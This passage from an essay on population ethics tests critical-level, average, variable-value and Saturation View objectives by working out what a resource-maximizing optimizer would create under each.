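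An optimizer can't maximize a ranking that leaves so many populations unranked against one another. In the running example with humans only, a range from 0 to 3 rules out populations below 18 billion, which are worse than the 18 billion at level 4, and populations above 368 billion, which are worse than the 368 billion at level 1. It doesn't rank the populations in between against one another. If small minds are possible, the world of 3.7 × 10¹⁷ small minds and no humans isn't ruled out either, because it has the highest score at α = 0 and so no other world can score higher at every α.

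The author must therefore add a rule for choosing among the unranked worlds. If the rule is to choose the world with the most total welfare, the optimizer creates the small minds. If the rule is to judge each world by its lowest score within the range, that score is always at α = 3, and the result is 18 billion humans at level 4. Averaging the scores over the range is equivalent to using α = 1.5, which gives 82 billion humans at level 2.5. Each of these rules reduces the range to a single critical level. A rule that allows a change only if it makes the world better keeps the range, but the outcome then depends on where the optimizer starts. If it starts with 100 billion humans at level 2.3, it will leave them as they are, and likewise if it starts with 300 billion at level 1.2.

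## Average views

To use a critical-level view, someone has to choose α. The average view needs no such choice, because it compares each new life with the lives of everyone else. Its objective is total welfare divided by the number of individuals:

Average = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N) / N

A new life raises the score if it is above the current average and lowers the score if it is below, however good the life is. If everyone else is at level 80, a new life at 70 makes the world worse on this view. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, say that philosophers often discuss the view but rarely endorse it, although the economist John Harsanyi defended it.

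### One life with everything

In the running example, N people who share the resources equally have an average welfare of 27.6 − ln N. The average falls with every person added, so the optimizer creates one person and gives them everything. That person has a welfare of 27.6 and enough resources to keep a trillion people at zero welfare. Two people would have 26.9 each. The optimizer does not go below one person because average welfare is undefined for an empty world.

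Nozick's utility monster also received everything, but it was extraordinarily good at turning resources into welfare. The person here is no better at this than anyone else. The second half of their resources adds 0.69 to their welfare, but could instead have supported 184 billion people at welfare level 1.

Small minds do badly under this objective because even one with all the resources would reach a welfare of only 0.004. The digital mind with ten times a human's capacity would reach 345, so an optimizer that could build it would create one of those instead of a human. The objective favors the mind that can reach the highest welfare in a single life, almost regardless of how efficiently it uses resources. This remains true when welfare has an upper limit. If welfare is 1 − c₀/c, ten billion people could each have 99% of the maximum, but the optimizer would still create only one person to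 gain the remaining 1%.

### Removing people below the average

An average also rises when someone below it drops out of the count. Suppose the average covers only those alive now, and four people with excellent lives have welfare levels of 92, 94, 96 and 98. The average is 95. If the person at 92 dies, it rises to 96, and the person at 94 is now furthest below it. If the people at 94 and 96 die too, the average rises to 98. An optimizer that could kill painlessly and without lowering the survivors' welfare would continue until all the survivors were equally well off. If resources were scarce, it would continue even then, because each death would leave more for the others.

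If the average covers everyone who ever lives, death doesn't remove anyone from it, just as on a critical-level view that counts complete lives. As long as the number of lives stays the same, a death raises this average only if it raises total welfare, so the average view gives no reason to kill beyond those the total view gives. But it adds a reason to prevent births, by killing if necessary, whenever the children's welfare would be below the average, even if their lives would have been excellent.

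### Background populations

This second kind of average always includes people who have already lived. Suppose 100 billion people have lived at level 1, and we can choose between a future with 10 billion people at level 4 and one with 100 billion at level 3. The overall average would be 1.27 with the first future and 2 with the second, so the average view favours the larger future, even though its people are worse off. Budolfson and Spears use this point to argue that the average and total views may disagree less about population policy than people assume, provided that future people will be better off than past ones.

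Tarsney and Thomas generalize it. They use the term "background population" for the lives that will be there whichever option we choose. Let the background contain N lives with an average welfare of a, and suppose the optimizer adds n lives with an average of w. The new average is (Na + nw)/(N + n), so the change is

n(w − a) / (N + n)

If N is much larger than n, the denominator is nearly the same for every option, so the ranking depends on n(w − a), which is the score on a critical-level view with α = a. Tarsney and Thomas prove that whenever this critical-level view ranks one addition above another, the average view agrees once the background population is large enough, and they give a formula for how large it must be.

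On an average view, adding one person at welfare level 27.6 to an otherwise empty world is better than adding 368 billion people at level 1. The ranking reverses if as few as 27 others have already lived at level 0, because the single person then brings the average to 0.99, while the 368 billion bring it almost to 1.

The best option changes more gradually. With the logarithmic curve, the change in the average is largest when the new lives have a welfare level of

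w = 1 + a + n/N

The last term is the number of new lives for each background life. It disappears as the background grows, which leaves the level of 1 + α that a critical-level view selects. For a background at level 0, an optimizer that can create only humans chooses as follows:

| Background lives | Humans added | Their welfare level |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 27.6 |
| 1 million | 10.5 million | 11.5 |
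| 100 billion | 116 billion | 2.2 |
| 10 trillion | 355 billion | 1.04 |
| 6.6 × 10¹⁷ | 368 billion | 1.00 |

The last row is the total-view optimum. Tarsney and Thomas point out that this makes an average utilitarian exploitable. They imagine total utilitarians in the Andromeda galaxy who want us to maximize total welfare in the Milky Way but can only send us messages. The Andromedans could create an astronomical number of small animals with bland lives and send us proof. If we were average utilitarians, we would then do what they wanted. Tarsney and Thomas don't think this is a strong reason to reject the average view, since nearly every agent can be exploited in some way.

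### How large the real background is

About 10¹¹ humans have ever lived. To count other mammals, Tarsney and Thomas start from a low estimate of 10¹¹ wild mammals alive at any time and assume that a tenth of them die each year. Over the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out, this gives 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals. A similar calculation gives 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates over 500 million years, most of them fish. They intend both figures as lower bounds, and real death rates were probably much higher.

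One might reply that a mouse should count as only a fraction of an individual in the average. If every mammal counts for a fiftieth, the weight the philosopher Shelly Kagan suggests for mice, the background population shrinks to about 10¹⁶. If we weight mammals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, it shrinks to about 10¹³, still a thousand times the present human population.

How much the size of the background population matters depends on the choice. Tarsney and Thomas consider a catastrophe that has a 50% chance of preventing a future population of 10¹⁷ people at level 2. They ask how much welfare each of the ten billion people alive now, all at level 1, should give up to reduce the risk by one in a billion. On the average view, each should give up about two billionths of a unit if there is no background population, about four millionths if there are 10¹³ background lives at level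 0, and about 0.02, or 2% of their welfare, if there are 10²⁰. The average view agrees closely with the corresponding critical-level view only in the last case.

We know much less about the average welfare of these background lives. If most are small animals that die young, Tarsney and Thomas expect the average to be close to zero and think it could well be negative. If most belong to advanced alien civilizations, it could be almost anything.

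### Insects in the background

Suppose the optimizer again chooses between humans and small minds, with a background population of 10¹⁹ past insects, each at welfare level 0.0001. That number is Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's rough estimate of how many insects are alive today. Tarsney and Thomas's 2020 draft of *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* mentions "quintillions of insects and other animals" at any time in Earth's recent history, which fits that order of magnitude, though neither figure is an exact count. Far more insects must have lived in the past, but at the same average welfare, a larger background would only bring the average view closer to its critical-level counterpart.

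That counterpart has a critical level of 0.0001. It selects about 1.35 × 10¹⁷ small minds at level 0.0002, and the exact maximum of the average is within 2% of this number. Each small mind contributes 0.0001, which gives a score of 1.35 × 10¹³. The best human option, 368 billion people at level 1, scores 3.7 × 10¹¹. The small minds' score is therefore about 37 times higher, compared with 100 times higher under the total view. The ratio is smaller because subtracting the critical level removes half of each small mind's welfare but almost none of a human's.

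In an empty world, the objective selected one human with a welfare of 27.6. In a world where average welfare is already 0.0001, the same objective selects more than 10¹⁷ minds whose lives are barely worth living. Adding them raises the average only to about 0.000101, but no other option raises it more.

Humans become the better choice once the background average exceeds about 0.00046, so the outcome depends on which species we include. The welfare levels in this table are invented:

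| Background | Its average | The optimizer adds |
|---|---:|---|
| 10¹¹ humans at level 1 | 1 | 68 billion humans at 2.7 |
| The same, and 10¹⁹ insects at 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1.35 × 10¹⁷ small minds at 0.0002 |
| The same, and 5 × 10²⁰ other vertebrates at 0.001 | 0.00098 | 368 billion humans at 1 |

If there were 10²² past insects instead of 10¹⁹, the average in the last row would fall to about 0.00014 and the optimizer would choose small minds again. So an author who chooses the average view to avoid setting a critical level still gets one, and its value depends on how fish felt hundreds of millions of years ago and whether insects feel anything.

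### What a powerful optimizer can't change

The convergence result requires a background population that the optimizer can't change. Most human decisions easily meet this condition. Tarsney and Thomas note that few of our choices change how many wild animals will live at each welfare level over the next century, so these animals, including at least 10¹⁴ vertebrates, also count as background. But an optimizer that controls the Earth's resources could change all these numbers. Its background consists of past lives and any beings too far away to reach.

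There may be a great many lives beyond our reach. According to Tarsney and Thomas, the whole universe is at least 100 times as large as the part we could ever reach, so if life arises in many places, at least about 99% of it is out of reach. But they call the existence of alien civilizations entirely speculative. Without aliens, the optimizer could eventually create more lives than Earth's past contains, and the average view would then no longer behave like a critical-level view.

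In the insect example, suppose the optimizer has a million times the resources. Small minds could now outnumber the background, but no number of them could raise the average above 0.006, because even a single one with all the resources would stay below that level. Humans can exceed that level, so the optimizer creates about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ of them at level 1.04, which raises the average to about 0.036. The optimizer switches from small minds to humans at roughly ten thousand times the original resources. Beyond that, it increasingly puts additional resources into quality. With 10¹⁸ times the original resources, the humans would be at level 22, whereas a total-welfare optimizer limited to humans would keep them at level 1 however much it had.

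One might prefer to average only over lives the optimizer can still affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that we have reason to make the world better, and it is hard to see why improving one part of it should count in an act's favour if the act makes the whole worse. They also show that an agent that averages this way can conflict with its later self. Suppose it must first create either a life at level 0 that ends before its next decision, or a life at level −1 that begins after that decision. It will then choose between creating three lives at level 5 and one at level 6.

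If the agent creates the life at 0, its later self ignores that life and picks the single one at 6, since 6 is a higher average than 5. From the earlier standpoint, the average is (0 + 6)/2 = 3. If the agent creates the life at −1, its later self has to count it and picks the three lives at 5, because (15 − 1)/4 = 3.5 is more than (6 − 1)/2 = 2.5. The agent therefore creates the life of suffering to influence its later choice. Creating the life at 0 and then the three at 5 would have been better from both standpoints. An agent that could bind itself to a plan might avoid the problem.

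### When the background average is negative

If average welfare is negative, the average view counts adding a life of suffering as an improvement whenever that life is less bad than the average. For example, adding ten people at −5 to ten people at −10 raises the average from −10 to −7.5.

Even when the optimizer could create better lives with the same resources, it sometimes chooses such lives because they raise the average more. Suppose the 10¹⁹ background insects are at −0.0002. The optimizer creates about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ small minds and gives each less than half the resources it needs to reach level 0, which leaves them at about −0.00008. This raises the average to −0.000178. The same resources could have created 10¹⁸ small minds at level 0, but that would have raised the average only to −0.000182, because fewer minds dilute the background less.

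The effect can occur however low the welfare of the added lives. If a large enough background population is at −200, adding a life at −100 counts as a gain of 100 and adding a life at 100 counts as a gain of 300. Adding a hundred lives at −100 is then better than adding ten at 100. Tarsney and Thomas observe that for almost any two welfare levels, some background population makes it better to add a population at the lower level.

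### Repugnant additions

The average view avoids the repugnant conclusion as Parfit stated it, because Z has a lower average than A. In *Repugnant conclusions*, Spears and Budolfson (2021) argue that this depends on comparing A and Z with nobody else in existence. They propose a broader definition, on which a view implies the repugnant conclusion if, for any number of excellent lives, there is some background population to which adding enough barely worthwhile lives would be better than adding the excellent ones.

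In one example, the background population is ten people at welfare −10, and we can add either ten people at 9 or 10,000 people at 0.000001. Adding the ten raises the average to −0.5, and adding the 10,000 raises it to about −0.01, so the average view favours the barely worthwhile lives. The total view favours the ten excellent lives, because they bring the total to −10, while the 10,000 leave it at almost −100. The total view therefore avoids some repugnant choices that the average view implies.

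The background population need not contain any suffering. If it consists of a million people at level 0.01, adding ten at level 100 raises the average only to 0.011. Adding 100 million people at 0.02 raises it to nearly 0.02, even if ten people at −100 are added with them. Spears and Budolfson prove that the same construction works for any view that meets two main conditions. Adding enough lives at one level must bring the population's overall welfare close to that level, and the view must sensibly rank populations in which everyone is equally well off, for instance by preferring more people at a higher positive level to fewer at a lower one. The total, average and standard variable-value views all meet these conditions.

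The theorem doesn't cover some views, such as maximin, which ranks worlds by their worst-off member. Spears and Budolfson show that these views still imply a related conclusion, that tiny benefits to enough people, including people who exist anyway, justify creating terrible lives instead of wonderful ones. They conclude that we can't use repugnance to choose between theories, since every plausible theory implies some version of the repugnant conclusion.

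That conclusion requires that an unaffected background population make no difference to how repugnant a choice is. A defender of the average view can deny this, since on that view the value of adding a life depends on who else exists. The theorem also lets us pick the background to suit the choice, whereas an optimizer has to work with the existing one. But this defence is weak if the real background is mostly small animals with welfare near zero, because the average view then selects barely worthwhile lives even though nobody picked the background to produce that result.

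## Variable-value views and the Saturation View

The average view gives no weight to the number of people, so in an otherwise empty world it favours one person who gets everything. The total view gives the trillionth barely worthwhile life as much weight as the first. Variable-value views compromise between the two by giving an added life a lot of value in a small population and very little in a large one.

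Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, proposed principles of this kind because many of us think that population growth has more value when there are few people than when there are many. Sider (1991), in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, explains the analogy with endangered species that motivates them. People go to great lengths to save the last few members of a species simply because there are so few, and perhaps human lives also have diminishing marginal value.

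The usual formula, which Spears and Stefánsson, in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, trace to Hurka's diagrams, is

Score = average welfare × f(N)

where f rises with the size of the population and levels off. Ng (1989), in *What should we do about future generations?*, called this number-dampened total utility, but he didn't recommend it for impartial comparisons. For those he adopted the total view, repugnant conclusion included. He thought we might still choose to be partial where our own interests are affected.

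### The running example with a dampened population

A simple choice for f is N/(N + K), where K is the population at which f reaches half its maximum. Average welfare times N is total welfare, so the score becomes

Score = total welfare / (N + K)

When N is much smaller than K, the denominator hardly changes and the score is proportional to total welfare. When N is much larger than K, the score is close to average welfare.

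In the running example, one more life adds w to the total and costs the others 1 between them. It also adds 1 to the denominator, so the net gain must exceed the current score to be worth having. The optimizer stops where

w − 1 = w × N/(N + K), which gives w = 1 + N/K

With K = 10⁹, the result is about 4.4 billion lives at level 5.4, each with 226 times the resources needed for subsistence. This is fairly close to what our imagined author wanted, but only because of the value of K:

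| K | Lives | Share of each (× c₀) | Welfare level |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10⁶ | 10.5 million | 95,000 | 11.5 |
| **10⁹** | **4.4 billion** | **226** | **5.4** |
| 10¹⁰ | 26 billion | 38 | 3.6 |
| 10¹¹ | 116 billion | 8.6 | 2.2 |
| 10¹² | 278 billion | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 10¹³ | 355 billion | 2.8 | 1.04 |

For K between a million and a trillion, the population stays within roughly a factor of ten of K. Choosing K therefore more or less determines the population, and we can't work out from the thought about endangered species whether K should be a million or a trillion.

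Some of these rows match the populations selected under the average view with a background of the same size at level 0. They must match, because dividing total welfare by N + K is the same as averaging over the N real people and K imaginary people with neutral lives.

Extra resources mostly improve lives instead of adding them. If R grows a hundredfold, the population less than doubles, to 8.4 billion, and the welfare level rises to 9.4. A total-welfare optimizer would create a hundred times as many people at level 1.

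The view avoids the repugnant conclusion because a population at level w always scores less than w. The 4.4 billion people score 4.42, so no population at level 4, however large, can outrank them. In an empty world, the view rules out small minds, as the average view did. But it protects small populations only weakly. A million people at level 13.8 score about 0.0138, slightly less than 2.3 billion people at level 0.02.

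A life improves the world only if its welfare is above the current score, so the view also implies the sadistic conclusion. Once the 4.4 billion exist, adding one life at −10 lowers the score less than adding ten lives at 2, if neither addition affects anyone else.

Hurka also faced the objection that his view might favour killing people whose welfare is positive but below average. *Killing and Average Utility* (2010) quotes his reply that no acceptable moral theory consists only of principles for comparing populations. Other principles must forbid us to take existing people's lives in pursuit of our population goals. That is reasonable for a moral theory, but such a constraint binds an optimizer only if someone has built it in.

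### How large K has to be

Spears and Stefánsson argue that a plausible judgement about one added life forces K to be enormous. They suppose that 120 billion people have lived at level 1, a billion people now live at level 2, which is excellent by present standards, and a trillion future people will live at level 10. They expect readers to agree that adding one more happy present-day professor, at level 2, would not make this history worse.

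The average level in this history is about 9, so adding the professor lowers it. Adding her can count as good on a variable-value view only if f is still rising steeply at a population of more than a trillion. With our function, the score before she is added must be no higher than 2, which requires K to be at least 3.9 × 10¹². In the running example, the optimizer would then create 338 billion people at level 1.09, almost the same world as it would create under the total view.

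Spears and Stefánsson use a slightly different f, 1 − e^(−N/α). Once they calibrate it to accept the professor, ten billion excellent lives rank below 1.3 trillion lives each with 1% as much welfare. On the total view, just over a trillion such lives would be enough. They find a difference of only 13% for another variable-value view, which weights people by their rank from the worst-off upwards. So these views avoid the repugnant conclusion as a claim about every excellent population, but they accept many instances of it.

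A defender of K = 10⁹ could say that in such a splendid future the professor's life really would make things slightly worse. Someone who finds that too harsh could limit how much any one person's welfare can contribute to the value of a world. Spears and Stefánsson mention this option and its drawback, which is that some enormous gains to people already well off would add no value.

### Ancient Egyptians and insects

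Hudson (1987), in *The diminishing marginal value of happy people*, rejects compromise theories like Hurka's and defends the total view. Sider retells Hudson's main objection. Suppose someone creates a hermit who has a worthwhile life but never meets anyone. On a compromise theory, the hermit may lower the value of the world if the ancient Egyptians lived very well, but raises it if they lived badly. It seems absurd that the Egyptians should matter here.

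Sider replies that a compromise theory needn't have this flaw. He describes a view called geometrism, which ranks people with positive welfare from best-off to worst-off and divides each person's welfare by a growing factor:

u₁ + u₂/r + u₃/r² + …

Here r is slightly above 1, and a similar but separate sum covers people with negative welfare. Adding a worthwhile life always raises the value, but the value of any number of lives at the same level stays below a fixed limit. Sider doesn't endorse geometrism, partly because of what it implies about distribution. In the running example, with r = 1 + 10⁻⁹, the optimizer creates 5.9 billion people with welfare levels spread evenly from 6.9 down to 1. The best-off person gets about 370 times as many resources as the worst-off, even though everyone turns resources into welfare equally well.

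Past lives, such as those of the ancient Egyptians, also affect which world an optimizer selects. As Tarsney and Thomas put it, variable-value views are averagist in the limit of large populations, and past lives may already have brought us near that limit. With K = 10⁹ and a background of 10¹¹ people at level 1, the optimizer adds 69 billion people at level 2.7, while the average view adds 68 billion. The solution with 4.4 billion people is therefore correct only if nobody else has ever lived.

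If past insects count, f is flat from the start. With 10¹⁹ of them, f already equals 1 to nine decimal places, and the optimizer creates 1.35 × 10¹⁷ small minds at level 0.0002, as it did on the average view. No value of K leads it to choose humans instead. A K far above 10¹⁹ makes the view behave like the total view, which also selects small minds. At intermediate values, K adds imaginary neutral lives to the background and pulls its average down towards zero, which favours small minds further.

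Spears and Stefánsson count only humans, because they think it is far from obvious how to include animal welfare in population ethics. Someone writing an objective for an optimizer could do the same, but the optimizer would then give no weight to what happens to animals.

### Counting each kind separately

*Moral Weight Doesn’t Accrue Linearly*, a forum post, suggests a different way to include animals. It argues that even if a chicken has some moral weight, there may be no number of chickens that together matter as much as a human, since an infinite series can have a finite sum. Like Hurka, it appeals to our view that it is worse for a species to fall from 1,000 members to none than from 1,001,000 to 1,000,000.

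Taken literally, the comparison suggests that each species should have its own levelling-off function. Suppose the objective calculates total welfare/(N + 10⁹) separately for humans and for small minds, then adds the two results. Background insects then no longer affect the human term. The optimizer uses about 0.01% of its resources on 8.5 billion small minds and nearly all the rest on humans.

But now it can gain by increasing the number of kinds, because each new kind starts at the steep end of its own curve. If it could create two kinds of human that the objective treats as different species, and divided the resources equally between them, the human part of the score would rise from 4.4 to 7.7. The result depends on what makes two lives different in kind, and whether the difference is a matter of degree.

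### How the Saturation View works

MacAskill and Tarsney propose the Saturation View as a remedy for monoculture. In the draft that Forethought published, only similar lives or experiences reduce the value of an additional one. The two plan to turn the draft into a joint paper.

Each life or experience has a type, which is its qualitative character. For an experience, this could include the kind of feeling, its complexity, what it represents and how long it lasts. Welfare isn't part of the type, so two experiences of the same type can differ in how good they are. The types form a landscape, in which the distance between any two types reflects how similar they are.

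MacAskill compares the landscape to a colour wheel lit by many small lamps. Each life sends current to the lamp above its own type and to those nearby, in proportion to its welfare. The total current at a point is its *intensity*. A concave function φ turns intensity into *illumination*, so each additional unit of current adds less light than the one before, and the light never reaches a fixed maximum. The value of a world is the sum of illumination over the whole landscape:

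V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) ds − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) ds

Here I⁺(s) is the intensity at point s from lives with positive welfare, and I⁻(s) is the intensity there from lives with negative welfare. C(s) is the most value that point s can contribute. The integral of C is finite, so there is a limit to how good any world can be.

The limit is needed because diminishing returns alone don't avoid the repugnant conclusion. A logarithm has diminishing returns but no limit, and it would bring the conclusion back, as it did in Armstrong's example.

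The limit also restricts which gambles are worth taking. If the best possible world has value 9, a guaranteed outcome worth 4.5 is at least as good as any gamble with a 50% chance of a better world and a 50% chance of an empty one. A total-welfare optimizer would give up the guaranteed outcome for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a large enough population.

### A model with nine types

MacAskill illustrates the view with a three-by-three grid of types. The eight outer cells hold types whose welfare is at least 0.01 above or below zero, and the centre cell holds the only type with welfare closer to zero. A life in an outer cell spreads its welfare equally over its own cell and all adjacent cells, including diagonally adjacent ones, while a life in the centre affects only the centre. The function is φ(x) = x/(x + 1), and each cell can contribute at most 1.

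In his first example, one corner type has two lives, at levels 3 and 5. Their combined welfare of 8 covers four cells with an intensity of 2 each. A life at level 6 in the neighbouring edge type covers six cells, including those four, with an intensity of 1 each. The four shared cells then have an intensity of 3 and are worth 0.75 each, and the other two have an intensity of 1 and are worth 0.5 each, for a total of 4. A life at −4 in another corner covers four cells with a negative intensity of 1, which subtracts 2 and leaves the world worth 2.

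We can use the same rules to compare a monoculture with a varied world:

| World | Value |
|---|---:|
| Any number of lives below level 0.01 | below 1 |
| 72 units of welfare in one edge type | 5.54 |
| Unlimited welfare in one edge type | below 6 |
| 20 units spread evenly over the eight outer types | 6.04 |
| 72 units spread evenly over the eight outer types | 7.90 |
| Unlimited welfare in all eight outer types | below 9 |

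A monoculture can add value in at most six cells, so its value stays below 6. A varied world with a total welfare of 20 is better than a monoculture of any size. Low-welfare lives do far worse because they are confined to one cell. No number of them can match a single life at level 1.2 in an edge cell, which has a value of 1.

These numbers exaggerate how quickly similarity starts to matter. MacAskill prefers versions in which φ stays almost linear until there are very many near-copies, and each life covers only a tiny part of the landscape. In these versions, two happy near-copies are worth almost twice as much as one.

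### The steps it rejects in the mere addition argument

Under the Saturation View, transitivity holds, but dominance addition and non-anti-egalitarianism can fail when the supposed improvement reduces variety. MacAskill accepts versions of both principles that apply only if everyone who exists in both worlds keeps the same type.

Suppose the nine-cell world starts with eight people at level 9, one in each outer cell, for a value of 7.90. We raise them all to 9.1 and add 100,000 people of the central type at 0.001. Nobody's type changes, and the value rises to 7.96. Next we set everyone's welfare to 0.005, which makes the distribution equal and raises total welfare from 172.8 to about 500. But lives at 0.005 can only be of the central type, so the eight outer types disappear and the value falls to just under 1.

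The rejected step is therefore the equalizing one, which most people find harder to give up than the addition. MacAskill argues that we were inclined to accept it because we overlooked variety, and points out that Parfit's world of muzak and potatoes is very uniform. This explains why someone might reject the single large step to Z, but it less clearly explains why they would reject the early rounds of the sequence, where excellent lives become slightly less excellent and could stay as varied as before.

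### Low-welfare lives

The argument would fail if barely worthwhile lives could light most of the landscape. MacAskill therefore assumes low-welfare confinement, his term for the claim that the best possible world of barely positive lives or experiences is worth less than the best world without them. In the nine-cell model, this follows from putting every low-welfare life in one cell. The full theory allows many low-welfare types in different places, as long as the regions they can light are worth little enough in total.

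MacAskill defends the assumption in two ways. One is to treat types and distances as part of the value theory, with no independent meaning. They represent "variety worth having", and our considered judgements determine which variety that is. He acknowledges that these judgements include the repugnance of the repugnant conclusion, and adds that one could appeal instead to the thought that a future without anything truly wonderful would be a terrible loss. Either way, the view is not independent evidence that Z is worse than A, because that judgement helped to determine the types and distances.

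His other defence relies on an ordinary notion of similarity. Some experiences, such as creative insight or awe at the sublime, seem impossible in a barely positive form, whereas riding a bicycle can be almost neutral. He sees no reason to think that many types exist only in the barely positive range. He also argues that this range is tiny compared with the range above it, so it should contain much less variety. That inference is doubtful. Welfare isn't part of a type on this view, so a narrow range of welfare could still include many qualitatively different experiences.

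Small minds are a hard case for this defence. A fish that senses electric fields and an insect that navigates by polarized light may have experiences quite unlike each other's and unlike ours. Even if such experiences are barely positive, they might cover a large area, unless we decide that this kind of variety isn't worth much. Other small minds, such as the yayfly's, might not be confined to the low-welfare region. The yayfly's lifetime total is small because its life is short, but its joy is intense and could fall outside that region if the units are experiences, as MacAskill prefers. Diminishing returns would then limit the value of many yayflies, since their joys are all alike.

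A reader of the draft raises a similar problem on Forethought's newsletter. Lives like those in Parfit's Roller-Coaster Z include every kind of wonderful experience, so enough of these lives could cover the full range of them. MacAskill accepts that, if experiences are the units, the view may rank such a world above a smaller population of excellent lives. He doesn't find that version of the conclusion repugnant, and he is commissioning research on whether most people do.

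### What an optimizer would select

The total view gives all resources to the most efficient kind of life, but the Saturation View can give most of them to a less efficient kind. Suppose humans and small minds occupy two separate regions of the landscape, each worth X/(X + 10⁹), where X is the total welfare in that region. Small minds are still 100 times as efficient. Because they need little to saturate their region, the optimizer gives them about 9% of the resources and humans 91%. If being confined to low welfare makes the small minds' region worth a hundredth of the humans', their share falls to about 1%.

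Within each region, however, only total welfare counts. The optimizer therefore creates 334 billion humans at level 1, the same welfare level as under the total view. MacAskill allows lives with higher welfare to light a wider area, which would raise the level, but he doesn't say by how much. The Saturation View mainly corrects for sameness and may leave most of the trade-off between quality and quantity unchanged.

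The choice of φ determines how soon the view corrects even for sameness. MacAskill suggests that it might take trillions of trillions of trillions of near-copies to bring a region more than halfway to its limit. In the running example, 3.7 × 10¹⁷ small minds would fall far short of that. The objective would be almost linear, so the optimizer would create only small minds unless their region were worth less than a hundredth of ours. A slowly saturating φ makes the view agree with the total view in ordinary decisions, which MacAskill counts as a merit, but it also allows an astronomically large monoculture.

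With enough resources, the optimizer would try to realize the full range of valuable forms of life, most of which may be nothing like us. In his replies to comments on the Forethought draft, MacAskill says that a future full of joyful and varied human-inspired lives could still achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if it lacked "inhuman, AI or alien-ish forms of life". He takes this to support Yudkowsky's view that a near-perfect future is a narrow target. Yudkowsky had imagined a mind that has almost all human values except boredom and spends eternity replaying a single optimized experience. Someone who chose the Saturation View mainly to avoid that outcome might be surprised that it leaves humans only a small part of the future.

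The optimizer also needs a numerical measure of distance between types. Suppose a programmer defines types by measurable features of a mind, and the optimizer finds that changing a background object's colour moves an experience into a different cell of the nine-cell grid. It can then repeat one experience with eight background colours and score close to 9, nearly the maximum, even though we would consider the resulting world a monoculture.

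MacAskill discusses a related danger in his replies. If exact copies count only once but slightly altered copies count in full, the best future consists of a huge number of almost identical lives. He rejects that view for this reason. The Saturation View avoids the problem because near-copies share the same region, but they do so only if the measure of distance treats trivial differences as trivial for every kind of mind the optimizer can design. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects to the whole idea of mapping experiences so that they can be measured and scored. Even if experiences can be mapped this way, there is a difficulty. If our considered judgements determine which variety is worth having, someone has to supply judgements about experiences that no human has had or imagined.

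Even for familiar lives, it's unclear how finely to divide them into types. One reader describes a life that includes friendship, romance, athletics, scholarship and art, and asks what would be wrong with copying it forever. If types are broad, this one life may already cover most of what matters. If they are narrow, a monk who paints only one kind of picture adds something new, but so does every other small variation, and the optimizer ends up producing lives that differ only slightly.

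### Variety that benefits nobody

Thornley's objection concerns MacAskill's two worlds, Variety and Homogeneity. Moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes somebody's life worse and nobody's life better. Ranking Variety above Homogeneity therefore violates the Pareto principle, which says that a world is worse if it is worse for some and better for none. Thornley cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that the question about a utopia is how good it is to live in, not how interesting it is to look at.

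MacAskill replies that the value of variety lies in the pattern of a whole world, so anyone who accepts it has already given up strict Pareto. Strict Pareto would also rule out any value in nature, art or knowledge beyond what they do for someone's welfare. He also compares a world to a single life. Most of us would rather have many different wonderful experiences than the best one repeated forever, even if we could never get bored. It is no objection that some moments are less than the best, because the life as a whole is richer. If the boundaries between people don't matter morally, the same should hold for a world.

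The first reply shows that the objection won't persuade someone who already values things other than welfare. The comparison with a single life is weaker than it looks, because a person who chooses a varied life can remember it, look forward to it and care about its shape, but nobody lives through the whole of Variety. The comparison has more force for those utilitarians who think we should choose between worlds as if we were going to live every life in them.

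Others doubt that we need to value variety for its own sake. One reader argues that relationships in a world of exact copies would be either fake or dull, so its people would be worse off than those in Variety, and the total view would already rank Homogeneity below Variety. Another grants that relationships may require different people, but notes that an optimizer could still copy a whole community, such as an improved Earth. They find many copies of an excellent planet much less troubling than many copies of one person. MacAskill's intuition would presumably apply to planets too, but less strongly.

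A reader named Vitalik worried that the view could favor inequality. If a billion people live equally good and similar lives, an extra unit of resources might raise the score more if it went to one person who became a wealthy tycoon, since that type of life doesn't exist yet. MacAskill agrees that this can happen. But the person's life must become different in character, since wealth and welfare alone don't change its type. If variety stays the same, inequality is never an improvement, and it is bad under a version of the view that gives extra weight to the worse-off.

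If whole lives are the units, the view has a related problem. It implies that we should help people with unusual lives before people with common ones, even when those with common lives are worse off and would gain more. This is one of MacAskill's main reasons for preferring experiences as the units.

### Suffering and distant lives

Some readers found it implausible that many different tortures are worse than one torture repeated, if the total suffering is the same. MacAskill has mixed intuitions about this, but replies that the Saturation View could treat all bad experiences as one type, so that variety would matter only among good ones.

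That change doesn't solve what he calls the problem of cheap suffering, which he considers the strongest argument against the view. If suffering saturates, adding more hardly matters where there is already a lot. In the nine-cell model, doubling a corner type's total welfare from −400 to −800 lowers the value of the world by only 0.020, while adding five lives at level 0.005 to an otherwise dark centre cell raises it by 0.024. An optimizer would therefore accept another 400 units of agony if that were the only way to create five barely worthwhile lives. If all suffering belongs to a single type, each victim's agony also makes every other kind of suffering count for less.

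If suffering adds up without limit and saturation applies only to good experiences, enough lives just below zero would outweigh any utopia, since a utopia's value has a ceiling. An optimizer would also give up near-certain bliss to remove a tiny chance of a vast amount of mild suffering. MacAskill thinks that any view with a lower limit on value, if it maximizes expected value, faces something like the problem that extra suffering counts for very little near the limit. He would set the limit so low that the problem arises only with astronomical numbers of near-copies, but a powerful optimizer might be able to create that many.

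Another objection is that the value of helping someone here may depend on what is happening in distant galaxies. MacAskill answers that distant lives affect this value only if they light the same region as ours. If two populations light separate regions, the value of both together is the sum of their values, so the Egyptians don't affect the value of creating people unlike them. Had perfect replicas of Egyptian society already existed trillions of times, he thinks it would be natural to prefer something new. This is an advantage over Hurka's view, because the 10¹⁹ background insects may saturate the insects' part of the landscape but leave the value of human lives almost unchanged if the two regions don't overlap.

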